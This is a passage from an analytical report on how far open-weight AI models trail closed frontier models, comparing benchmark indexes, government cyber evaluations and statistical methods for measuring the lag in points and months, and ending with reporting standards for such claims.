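Some of these would lengthen the lag measured on private benchmarks and none clearly shortens it, so the estimate of 8 to 10 months could be too high. The researchers speculate, however, that open-weight models trail by even more on real tasks, because developers also train on the general kinds of task that appear in private benchmarks.

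The older study *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* compares models on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model on this benchmark, but it did not match OpenAI's first reasoning models. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no other open-weight model had matched them either. On tests like this, open models had still not reached o1-preview's scores when DeepSeek-R1 was released, so those lags entered the data later, as long ones. Part of the growth in the lag after its low point in January 2025 may therefore come from the jump in closed models' scores in September 2024.

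### A chart with the opposite trend

The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, finds the longest lag at almost the same point where the threshold study finds the shortest. It estimates that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind. The lag had fallen to 2.2 months by April 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months in June, for GLM-5.2.

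DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out less than a month apart, so some of the disagreement depends on which one is taken as the start of the trend. The tracker also shows only the 23 of 324 open-weight models that set a record, and it measures the lag on the day of each record. An apparent increase from 2.2 months to 3.4 can therefore hide a decrease. The best open-weight models before GLM-5.2, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, had scored 44 on the index, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag had grown from 2.2 months to about 3.9 by the day before GLM-5.2's release, which then reduced the lag to 3.4.

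GLM-5.2 therefore shortened the lag by about half a month. The score gap to Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, shrank much more, from 16 points to 9. The seven-point gain reduced the lag so little because closed models had moved through the same range of scores in about two weeks, between February and March 2026.

The tracker scores every model, old or new, on the index's current tests. Models from 2023 score so low on them that their order is largely noise, and the tracker's maker removed one small model, Solar Mini, that scored above stronger ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. This objection applies most to the earliest models and less to the recent fall in the lag.

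The mix of skills in the index explains that fall better. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, repeats the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis datasets. The average lag stayed just under 5 months throughout. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but it rose moderately on most of the others. An index with a lot of coding can therefore show open-weight models catching up while they fall somewhat further behind on most other skills.

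Kimi K3 is an extreme case. In July 2026 it led a public, preference-based ranking of front-end coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Its lag on that ranking was zero, but on FrontierMath Tier 4 it scored 39% when some closed models were already close to 90%.

### Testing the logistic explanation

*How far do open weights trail the frontier* explains the short lags at the end of the tracker's chart differently. The tracker's lags diverge there from those on the ECI, and the author suggests this might be due to the missing logistic assumption.

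A logistic rescaling of the finished Artificial Analysis index cannot explain why it disagrees with the ECI. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves unchanged the dates on which models cross a given threshold, provided the threshold is rescaled too. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both score 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, so they would still be tied after such a rescaling, but GLM-5.2 scores 4.5 points lower than GPT-5.4 on the ECI.

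The remaining possibility is to fit a logistic curve to every question before combining the results. Suppose all models answer the same questions and all the curves are equally steep. If θ is a model's capability, δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the difficulties of the questions, and σ is the logistic curve, then the best-fitting θ satisfies:

σ(θ − δ₁) + σ(θ − δ₂) + … = number of questions the model answered correctly

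The left side is the expected number of right answers from a model of capability θ. It always increases with θ, so a model with more right answers gets a higher capability. The logistic assumption alone therefore ranks the models in the same order as their plain average scores and leaves every lag the same.

The ECI gives each benchmark its own steepness, and its models have not all been run on the same benchmarks. Steeper benchmarks then count for more, which can change the order of the models and therefore the lag. A simple weighted average could do the same. So the suggestion is wrong as stated, though fitting curves can still affect the lag through the weight it gives each benchmark.

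The charts' lag estimates differ by about a factor of two, both for GLM-5.2 and for the record-setters of April 2026. That month, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on the ECI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the tracker's chart. The most likely cause is that the charts choose and weight tests differently, since the lag varies so much between coding and everything else.

Someone pointed out in a reply to the post that Epoch AI's own study agrees closely with the Artificial Analysis chart. They agree mainly because Epoch AI counted near-ties as catching up, which shortened the lag it measured and happened to offset the difference between the indexes.

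### The British institute's matched models

Matched-model comparison doesn't require an index. Testers run an open-weight model and several older closed models on the same tasks, then look up when the closed model with the most similar results came out. AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for best open-weight model at hacking.

The 70 short exercises comprise 18 for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at every exercise. On the simulated corporate network, AISI averaged ten runs per model. The matches were:

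| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 |

The matches on the short exercises look reliable. GLM-5.2 was comparable to the same closed models at all four difficulty levels, although one exercise makes up an eighth of the expert level. The matches also stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 exercises and let the models process 20 times as much text.

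The last row of the table does not fit AISI's summary that recent open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the closed frontier, so the frontier must have passed DeepSeek V4-Pro's level at least seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro was released. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking skills.

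In earlier internal tests, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The lags of 4 and 5 months on the short exercises are clearly below that range, while the lags on the network, just under 7 months for one model and more than 7 for the other, are within it. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag, at least in 2026.

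### The hacking gap in points

The narrowing of the lag on the short exercises is based on matches with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. Those models came out before the April jump in closed models' hacking scores, which a score gap measured after April includes.

Scores on the simulated network show that this gap widened. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, a gap of 17.5 steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, the closed model that AISI used to mark the frontier of November 2025. The frontier was therefore at about step 11 at the end of 2025, so the gap was at most about 11 steps, even if open-weight models had completed none. It grew by at least 6 steps in little more than half a year.

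Kimi K3 then averaged 17 steps, which cut the gap to 11.5 steps once Moonshot published the model's weights. That is still about as large as the largest gap possible at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulation in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

Scores on ExploitBench, a test of how far models get with 41 known flaws in browser software, show the same pattern over a shorter time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from early July, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the best closed model, Mythos Preview, scored 57%. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported 32% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap had grown from 36 points to 44, even though the best open-weight score had risen. GLM-5.2 scored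 3 points higher in the later report than in the first, which gives an idea of how much a model's score varies between tests.

In AISI's tests, the lag shrank on the short exercises, while the score gap grew on the network, where the lag may not have changed much. Firm evidence that the lag and the score gap moved in opposite directions would require both changes on the same test.

The Decoder writes that Kimi K3's results fit the earlier pattern of a four-to-seven-month lag. A gap of 11.5 steps can't confirm that without the date when a closed model first averaged 17 steps, and the joint assessment doesn't match Kimi K3 to any closed model.

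### The American institute's estimates

CAISI estimates a lag from an overall capability score. It fits the equally steep logistic curves described above to individual questions, giving equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that scores 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI then fits straight lines through the record-setting American and Chinese models and compares their dates. The comparison is by country, but the leading Chinese models it covers are open-weight.

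In May 2026 CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, similar to GPT-5, which was about 8 months older. DeepSeek had reported results that put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months older. CAISI's test scores in the next table show how the choice of benchmark could produce such different lags.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Difference (points) |
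|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, private) | 46 | 63 | −17 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro does worst on the two private tests, as one would expect from the threshold study. But it also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a public website. Its best results are in mathematics and science, where both models score near or above 90%, so there is little room for a difference. Score ceilings and tuning to public tests could both produce this pattern, so the table can't distinguish between them. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out choosing them to make DeepSeek look bad.

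CAISI's scores also illustrate what happens when one divides a gap by the wrong speed. GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the May evaluation, scored 1260, or 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5 scored about 800 as well, closed models had gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which scored 999, and another 261 in the two and a half months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. Those speeds are 33 and 104 points a month. Dividing 460 by the recent speed gives a lag of 4.4 months, and dividing it by the earlier one gives 14, when the matched model was about 8 months old. (The recent speed is inflated because GPT-5.5 had only just come out.)

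In July, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind. That lag is two months shorter than in May, but CAISI changed its tests in between. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, which had a fifth of the weight in May and was where DeepSeek V4 Pro had its largest deficit in the table. Leaving it out could have shortened the lag even if open-weight models had made no progress.

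GLM-5.2 now has six published or directly calculable lags for the same release date:

| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking exercises | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
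| ECI, without ties | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

AISI and CAISI used different hacking tests and both identified Opus 4.6 as the matching model, which makes a four-month lag on such tasks fairly credible. For general capability, estimates range from 3.4 to 6.9 months, and that spread is larger than most of the changes in lag over time that people try to detect.

### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

The lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, depends on which date counts as its release. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting to the day anyone could download the model, which is the relevant date for defenders, makes the lag half a month longer than counting to the announcement.

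Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which their company, Anthropic, announced in April. If the two were equally capable, the lag would be a little over four months to GLM-5.3's announcement and nearly five to the release of its weights. It would also mean that open-weight models had repeated at least part of the April jump, and AISI's July results gave no way to predict that. But Fasano and colleagues describe only a similar kind of ability, which does not mean the models would score equally.

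Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 further behind, at 6 to 7 months on the Cyber ECI. Counting back from the August announcement gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch published the result, gives March or April, which could include Mythos Preview. A two-month difference in the starting date therefore determines whether this lag covers the April jump.

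### Furniture assembly

Epoch AI found a similar lag, about 7 months, on a very different task, a furniture benchmark that tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The idea seems to come from a staff outing described in Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*. The group laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of furniture, gave AI models the manual and asked them at which step each part first appears.

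The best score on the 60 photographs rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, or 5.2 points a month. If the rise was steady, the closed frontier was at about 44% seven months before it reached 80%, so a 7-month lag corresponds to a score gap of about 36 points. A logistic rise between the same two scores gives almost exactly the same gap.

With 60 photographs, a score of 44% has a typical chance error of about 6 points, which equals a little over a month of progress at this speed.

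## What it takes to say the gap is closing or widening

Researchers who measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in 2025 and 2026 have variously described it as slightly larger, narrower or steadily growing. These claims conflict less than they seem, because they cover different periods and skills and use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. Some are also stronger than their data support.

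### Five claims side by side

Two of the claims that the gap is narrowing come from AISI. Its July 2026 study of hacking found a narrower gap than in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the gap in general capability had narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months. The 4-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the 8-month figure, which is an upper bound, comes from METR's measurements of task length.

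| Claim | Periods compared | What counts as catching up | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: slightly larger | January 2023 to October 2025; January to May 2026 | not being significantly worse, judged differently in each study | ECI |
| AISI: narrower in hacking | open-weight models from January to September 2025; two models from April and June 2026 | similar results on the same tasks | short exercises, simulated network |
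| AISI: narrower in general | two years to late 2025 | matching or beating the closed model's score | Artificial Analysis index, METR task length |
| Threshold study: growing | since January 2025 | reaching a set score, with no allowance for noise | 17 benchmarks |
| Cloutier and colleagues: catch-up time halves | three eras from 2022 to 2026 | reaching the score of the era's first closed model | four benchmarks per era, new ones each time |

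All five claims are about months. Only Epoch AI also published a gap in points that readers can compare across its two periods.

Epoch AI estimated a 4-month lag for early 2026 and called it slightly larger than the 3.5 months in its October 2025 study. But the earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the new figure is well within it. The two studies also used different tie rules and different averages. For both reasons, their headline figures can't establish that the gap has widened or narrowed.

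Using the same method for both periods is fairer. The next table does this with Epoch AI's scores, averaging over days and not counting ties as catching up.

| Period | Average gap (points) | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to October 2025 | 7.7 | at least 6.2 |
| July 2024 to October 2025 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| January to May 2026 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The lag in 2026 is at most 0.8 months longer than in the whole earlier period, and 3 months longer than in the part of that period from July 2024. "Slightly larger" fits the first comparison but is too weak for the second. The second comparison, though, starts on the day Llama 3.1-405B brought open-weight models almost level with closed ones, which makes the earlier lag look short. Small differences between rows mean little, because the first two rows use Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 and the last uses those from May.

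AISI's claim about hacking holds for its short exercises but not for the simulated network, where the lags were no shorter than in 2025. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) extended the claim to AI models in general, although the article's first sentence limits it to hacking.

AISI's other claim and the threshold study's can both be true. According to AISI, the general gap narrowed in the year and a half before January 2025, and its direction since then depends on the choice of tests. The threshold study also has its turning point in January 2025. A gap that shrinks for a year and a half and then grows a little is still smaller than it was two years earlier.

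The threshold study measures growth in the lag from the lowest point of its own curve. Any series that has left its lowest point has risen, so a rise alone is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The growth of the lag on both the private and the public benchmarks is stronger evidence. Those two sets share no tests, but they share models, so their results are not fully independent. A single release, DeepSeek-R1, is near the low point of both.

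### Choosing where a trend starts and ends

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of several major open-weight releases on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka chose this index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its main index from version to version. He counted the lag from the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public.

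| Open-weight model | Month | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |

The lag appears to have grown by 24 days if Kimi K3 is compared with Llama 3.1-405B, but to have shrunk by 35 days if the comparison starts six months later, with DeepSeek-R1. Raschka doesn't say that the lag grew or shrank, only that several flagship releases were roughly 2 to 6 months behind.

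The end date matters just as much. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A study that stopped on 8 November would include the new open-weight leader but none of these closed models. Extending the study to 18 November would add only ten days to the final lag, but could add a lot to the final score gap. By 3 December, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

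Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8. The smaller number doesn't mean the gap had been closing since the spring. Kimi K3 halved it in July, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of Mozilla's reading. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

Averaging the lag over a period helps only if the period covers whole cycles. Suppose each new open-weight model cuts the lag to 3 months, and the lag then climbs steadily to 9 months before the next one arrives. Every cycle is the same, but the average lag is 4.5 months over the first half and 7.5 over the second. Comparing the first half of one cycle with the second half of a later one would therefore show the gap widening by 3 months when there is no long-term trend. A simple check is to move each end of both periods by a few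 months and see whether the direction of the trend stays the same.

### How long until open-weight models get there

The forward-looking lag is the score gap divided by open-weight models' future speed. Suppose the gap is 9 points, the closed frontier has been rising at 15 points a year, and open-weight models will gain 12 points a year. The backward-looking lag is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6 years, or 7.2 months. The forward-looking lag is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 years, or 9 months. If open-weight models gained 18 points a year instead, the forward-looking lag would fall to 6 months, while the backward-looking lag would still be 7.2 months.

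The backward-looking lag is suited to judging how well open-weight developers have kept up so far. Defenders need the forward-looking lag, because they must finish their repairs before open-weight models match today's best closed model. In this example, the backward-looking lag would understate their preparation time by almost two months. If open-weight models improved by more than 15 points a year, it would overstate that time, which is more dangerous.

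scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both lags when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. To look forward, scaling01 fitted a trend line to the leading Chinese models and extended it to 161, an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which had no official ECI score. The line reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026. Separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai gave 8.6 and 8.8 months. The forward-looking lag was thus about twice the backward-looking one, partly because Mythos Preview was a large jump that the backward-looking lag could not register.

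These waits start in April, so a defender who read them in July, more than three months later, had about 5 to 8 months left.

The first outcome suggests that open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than the central forecasts predicted. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. If scaling01 is right, open-weight models took at most 7 months to match Mythos Preview. The test is imperfect because the forecasts were for the ECI, and open-weight models tend to look closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

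The two lags are also easy to confuse when scores grow exponentially. Mozilla estimates that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can, and that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, which takes 4.4 months at the closed models' pace. Mozilla reports this figure as the lag, but its heading describes it as the time open-weight models take to reach the best closed model's current task length. At their own pace, they would need 3.1 months.

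### Gaps that nobody has closed yet

A forward-looking lag can also be estimated from past waits instead of a speed, by taking the typical time that open-weight models took to match the scores closed models reached. This is difficult because open-weight models still haven't matched some of those scores, so the full length of those waits is unknown.

Suppose closed models opened five gaps. Open-weight models caught up on three of them, after 4, 5 and 6 months, and the other two are still open after 9 and 10 months. Those first three gaps average 5 months, but that average leaves out the two longest. If the two open gaps ended today, the average of all five would be 6.8 months. Because they are still open, the true average must be higher, but nobody can calculate it yet.

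Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses an unfinished wait for as long as it has lasted. Here it works as follows:

| Months since the gap opened | Gaps still open just before | Gaps that close | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
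| 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The share falls below half at 6 months, so the median wait is 6 months, one month longer than the average of the closed gaps. Taking the middle of the five waits gives the same answer here, because both unfinished waits are already longer than 6 months. The method is useful when an unfinished wait is short. If a sixth gap has been open for 4.5 months, it counts among the open gaps at month 4 but is excluded from month 5 onward. The shares at months 4, 5 and 6 become 83%, 63% and 42%, and the median stays at 6 months.

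The estimate assumes that gaps still open will close at about the same rate as earlier gaps did at the same age. That assumption would fail if closed developers had found something much harder to copy. The estimate also treats gaps as independent evidence, though one strong open-weight model can close a dozen on the same day. The roughly 110 lags in the threshold study come from far fewer releases.

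Unclosed gaps matter most when researchers plot each lag at the date of the closed model's release. If a closed model came out three months ago, open-weight models either matched it within three months or haven't matched it yet. A chart that leaves out the unmatched models can show only short lags in its most recent part, so open-weight models will seem to be catching up even if they aren't. To avoid this, AISI draws dotted lines for the closed models that no open-weight model had matched by the third quarter of 2025.

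The threshold study avoids that problem by plotting each lag at the open-weight model's release. This method has a milder problem at the start of the chart. If the oldest closed model in the data is from March 2023, no lag plotted in September 2023 can exceed six months. The early lags are then too short, which can make the lag seem to grow over the first year or two. This should matter little by January 2025, when the lag starts to rise in the threshold study, because almost two years of closed models were available for comparison.

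The choice between the two dates should depend on the question. Open-weight release dates suit a claim about how far behind new open-weight models are when they are released. Closed release dates suit a claim about how long closed developers keep an ability to themselves, provided the data include closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet.

### New tests for each period

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so any long trend has to span different tests. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into an early era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. They chose four benchmarks for each era and measured how long open-weight models took to match that era's first closed model.

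| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but this depends on a single wait per era and on which model they measure it from. In the early era, they found that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o was then a little over 7 months old. If that wait represented the early era, the sequence would be 7, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which does not halve with each era. In the agentic era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. They measured from Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from its release.

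Their scores in points are even harder to compare across eras. On each of the four benchmarks, they set the era's best result to 100 and scaled the other models' results to match, then averaged the four scores. The gap was 35.8 points at the start of the early era (GPT-3.5 Turbo against Llama-2-70B) and 12.1 at the start of the reasoning era (o1-preview against DeepSeek-R1). But each gap depends on the results of models that came later. Suppose a closed model answers 30% of the questions correctly and an open-weight one 20%. If the best model of the era reaches 40%, their scaled scores are 75 and 50, a gap of 25. If it reaches 80%, their scaled scores are 37.5 and 25, and the gap halves to 12.5 even though neither model's own results have changed.

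The scaling also changes how much each of the four benchmarks counts, which can change which model is ahead. By August 2026, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the agentic set but was 5.2 ECI points behind it in Epoch AI's data. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work.

Changing the tests was reasonable, because neither the early benchmarks nor today's can distinguish between models in both periods. But the change then affects the measured trend. One way to separate its effect from a real change in the lag is to run models from the changeover period on both the old and new tests. If the lag on the same date is 9 months on the old tests and 6 on the new ones, then 3 months of any apparent narrowing later come from the new tests.

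### A forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) derives its exact date from a trend in the lag. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which runs AI models for paying customers. Such a company gains when people trust open-weight models, because outsiders can't normally host closed ones.

Dborin took the backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, fitted a straight line to it and extended the line until the lag reached zero, around 3 December 2026, about six months after the post. The title is a joke about this method, since Dborin's average over 18 datasets is flat and gives no such date. This conclusion is less convenient for Doubleword than the headline, which is a reason to trust it more.

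By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. He used a different Artificial Analysis index from Dborin's, so this isn't an exact test, but three months is far from zero. The lag had grown from 64 days a month earlier because no better open-weight model had come out since.

One did come out two days before the forecast date, though it didn't take the lead. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind at release. Amazon's own comparison shows how much the verdict depends on the test:

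| Model | DeepSWE (public coding test, %) | Amazon's held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |

On DeepSWE, both open-weight models beat both closed ones, so someone looking only at that test could say the forecast came true early. But on the tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training data, the open-weight models trail by 15 to 27 points. Amazon ran these tests itself, and the comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2.

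Extending a straight line through past lags is likely to give the wrong date for the gap closing. The line ignores the sawtooth pattern in the lags, and it can't account for a fall in the lag that ends because the frontier changed speed months earlier.

Such dates are also unstable. On the online tracker's figures for the same index, a straight line from DeepSeek-V3's lag of 9.8 months through DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2 months reaches zero in September 2026. If the line instead runs through GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 with a lag of 3.4 months, it reaches zero about half a year later, around March 2027.

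Fitting curves to the scores themselves avoids the sawtooth, but the answer still depends on the index. In scaling01's fits for Chinese and American models, the curves cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the ECI.

### Points, months or both

One argument for reporting only points is that the score gap needs the fewest decisions. It requires two scores from the same day, with no search through old releases and no rule for ties. Epoch AI makes a similar observation about its own study, where it found the average gap by simple subtraction but needed many random redraws of the data to estimate the lag. The score gap also changes as soon as a closed model makes a large jump, while a lag in months does not, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to warn people.

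The argument for reporting only months is that a trend in the point gap may only reflect the frontier's speed or a benchmark's ceiling. A lag in months also keeps its meaning when testers replace an outdated benchmark, whereas a 5-point gap on the old test isn't comparable to a 5-point gap on the new one.

Reporting both the score gap and the lag in months lets readers check each number against the other. If dividing the gap by the lag gives an unlikely speed for the frontier, as it does for Epoch AI's 8 points and 4 months, the two numbers probably describe different periods or use different tie rules. People may still quote whichever number suits them, as Sicherl found with wages, but they can do that more easily when a study publishes only one.

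For a claim about a trend, reporting the gap in both points and months is worth the extra work, because most readers will take "the gap is closing" to mean that open-weight models are nearer in both ability and time. Points alone are reasonable for someone choosing a model today, as are months alone when the tests have no common scale.

### The minimum to report

A claim that the gap is closing or widening should come with:

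- **The tests.** Name the benchmarks and their versions, and use the same ones in both periods. If they changed, give the lag on the old and the new set for one shared date.
- **The periods.** Give the start and end dates and the major releases just outside them, and say whether moving the dates by a few months reverses the result.
- **The lag's definition.** Say whether it looks backward or forward, whether the average is over days, scores or releases, and whether a release means the announcement or the publication of the weights.
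- **The tie rule.** Apply the same one in both periods, and give the result without it as well.
- **Both distances.** Give the score gap and the lag for each period, and name the closed models that the open-weight ones matched, so that readers can look up the dates.
- **The unclosed gaps.** Say how many there are and how long they have been open.
- **The uncertainty of the change.** Two lags that are each uncertain by a month, for independent reasons, differ by an amount that is uncertain by 1.4 months. A change smaller than that is no evidence of a trend.
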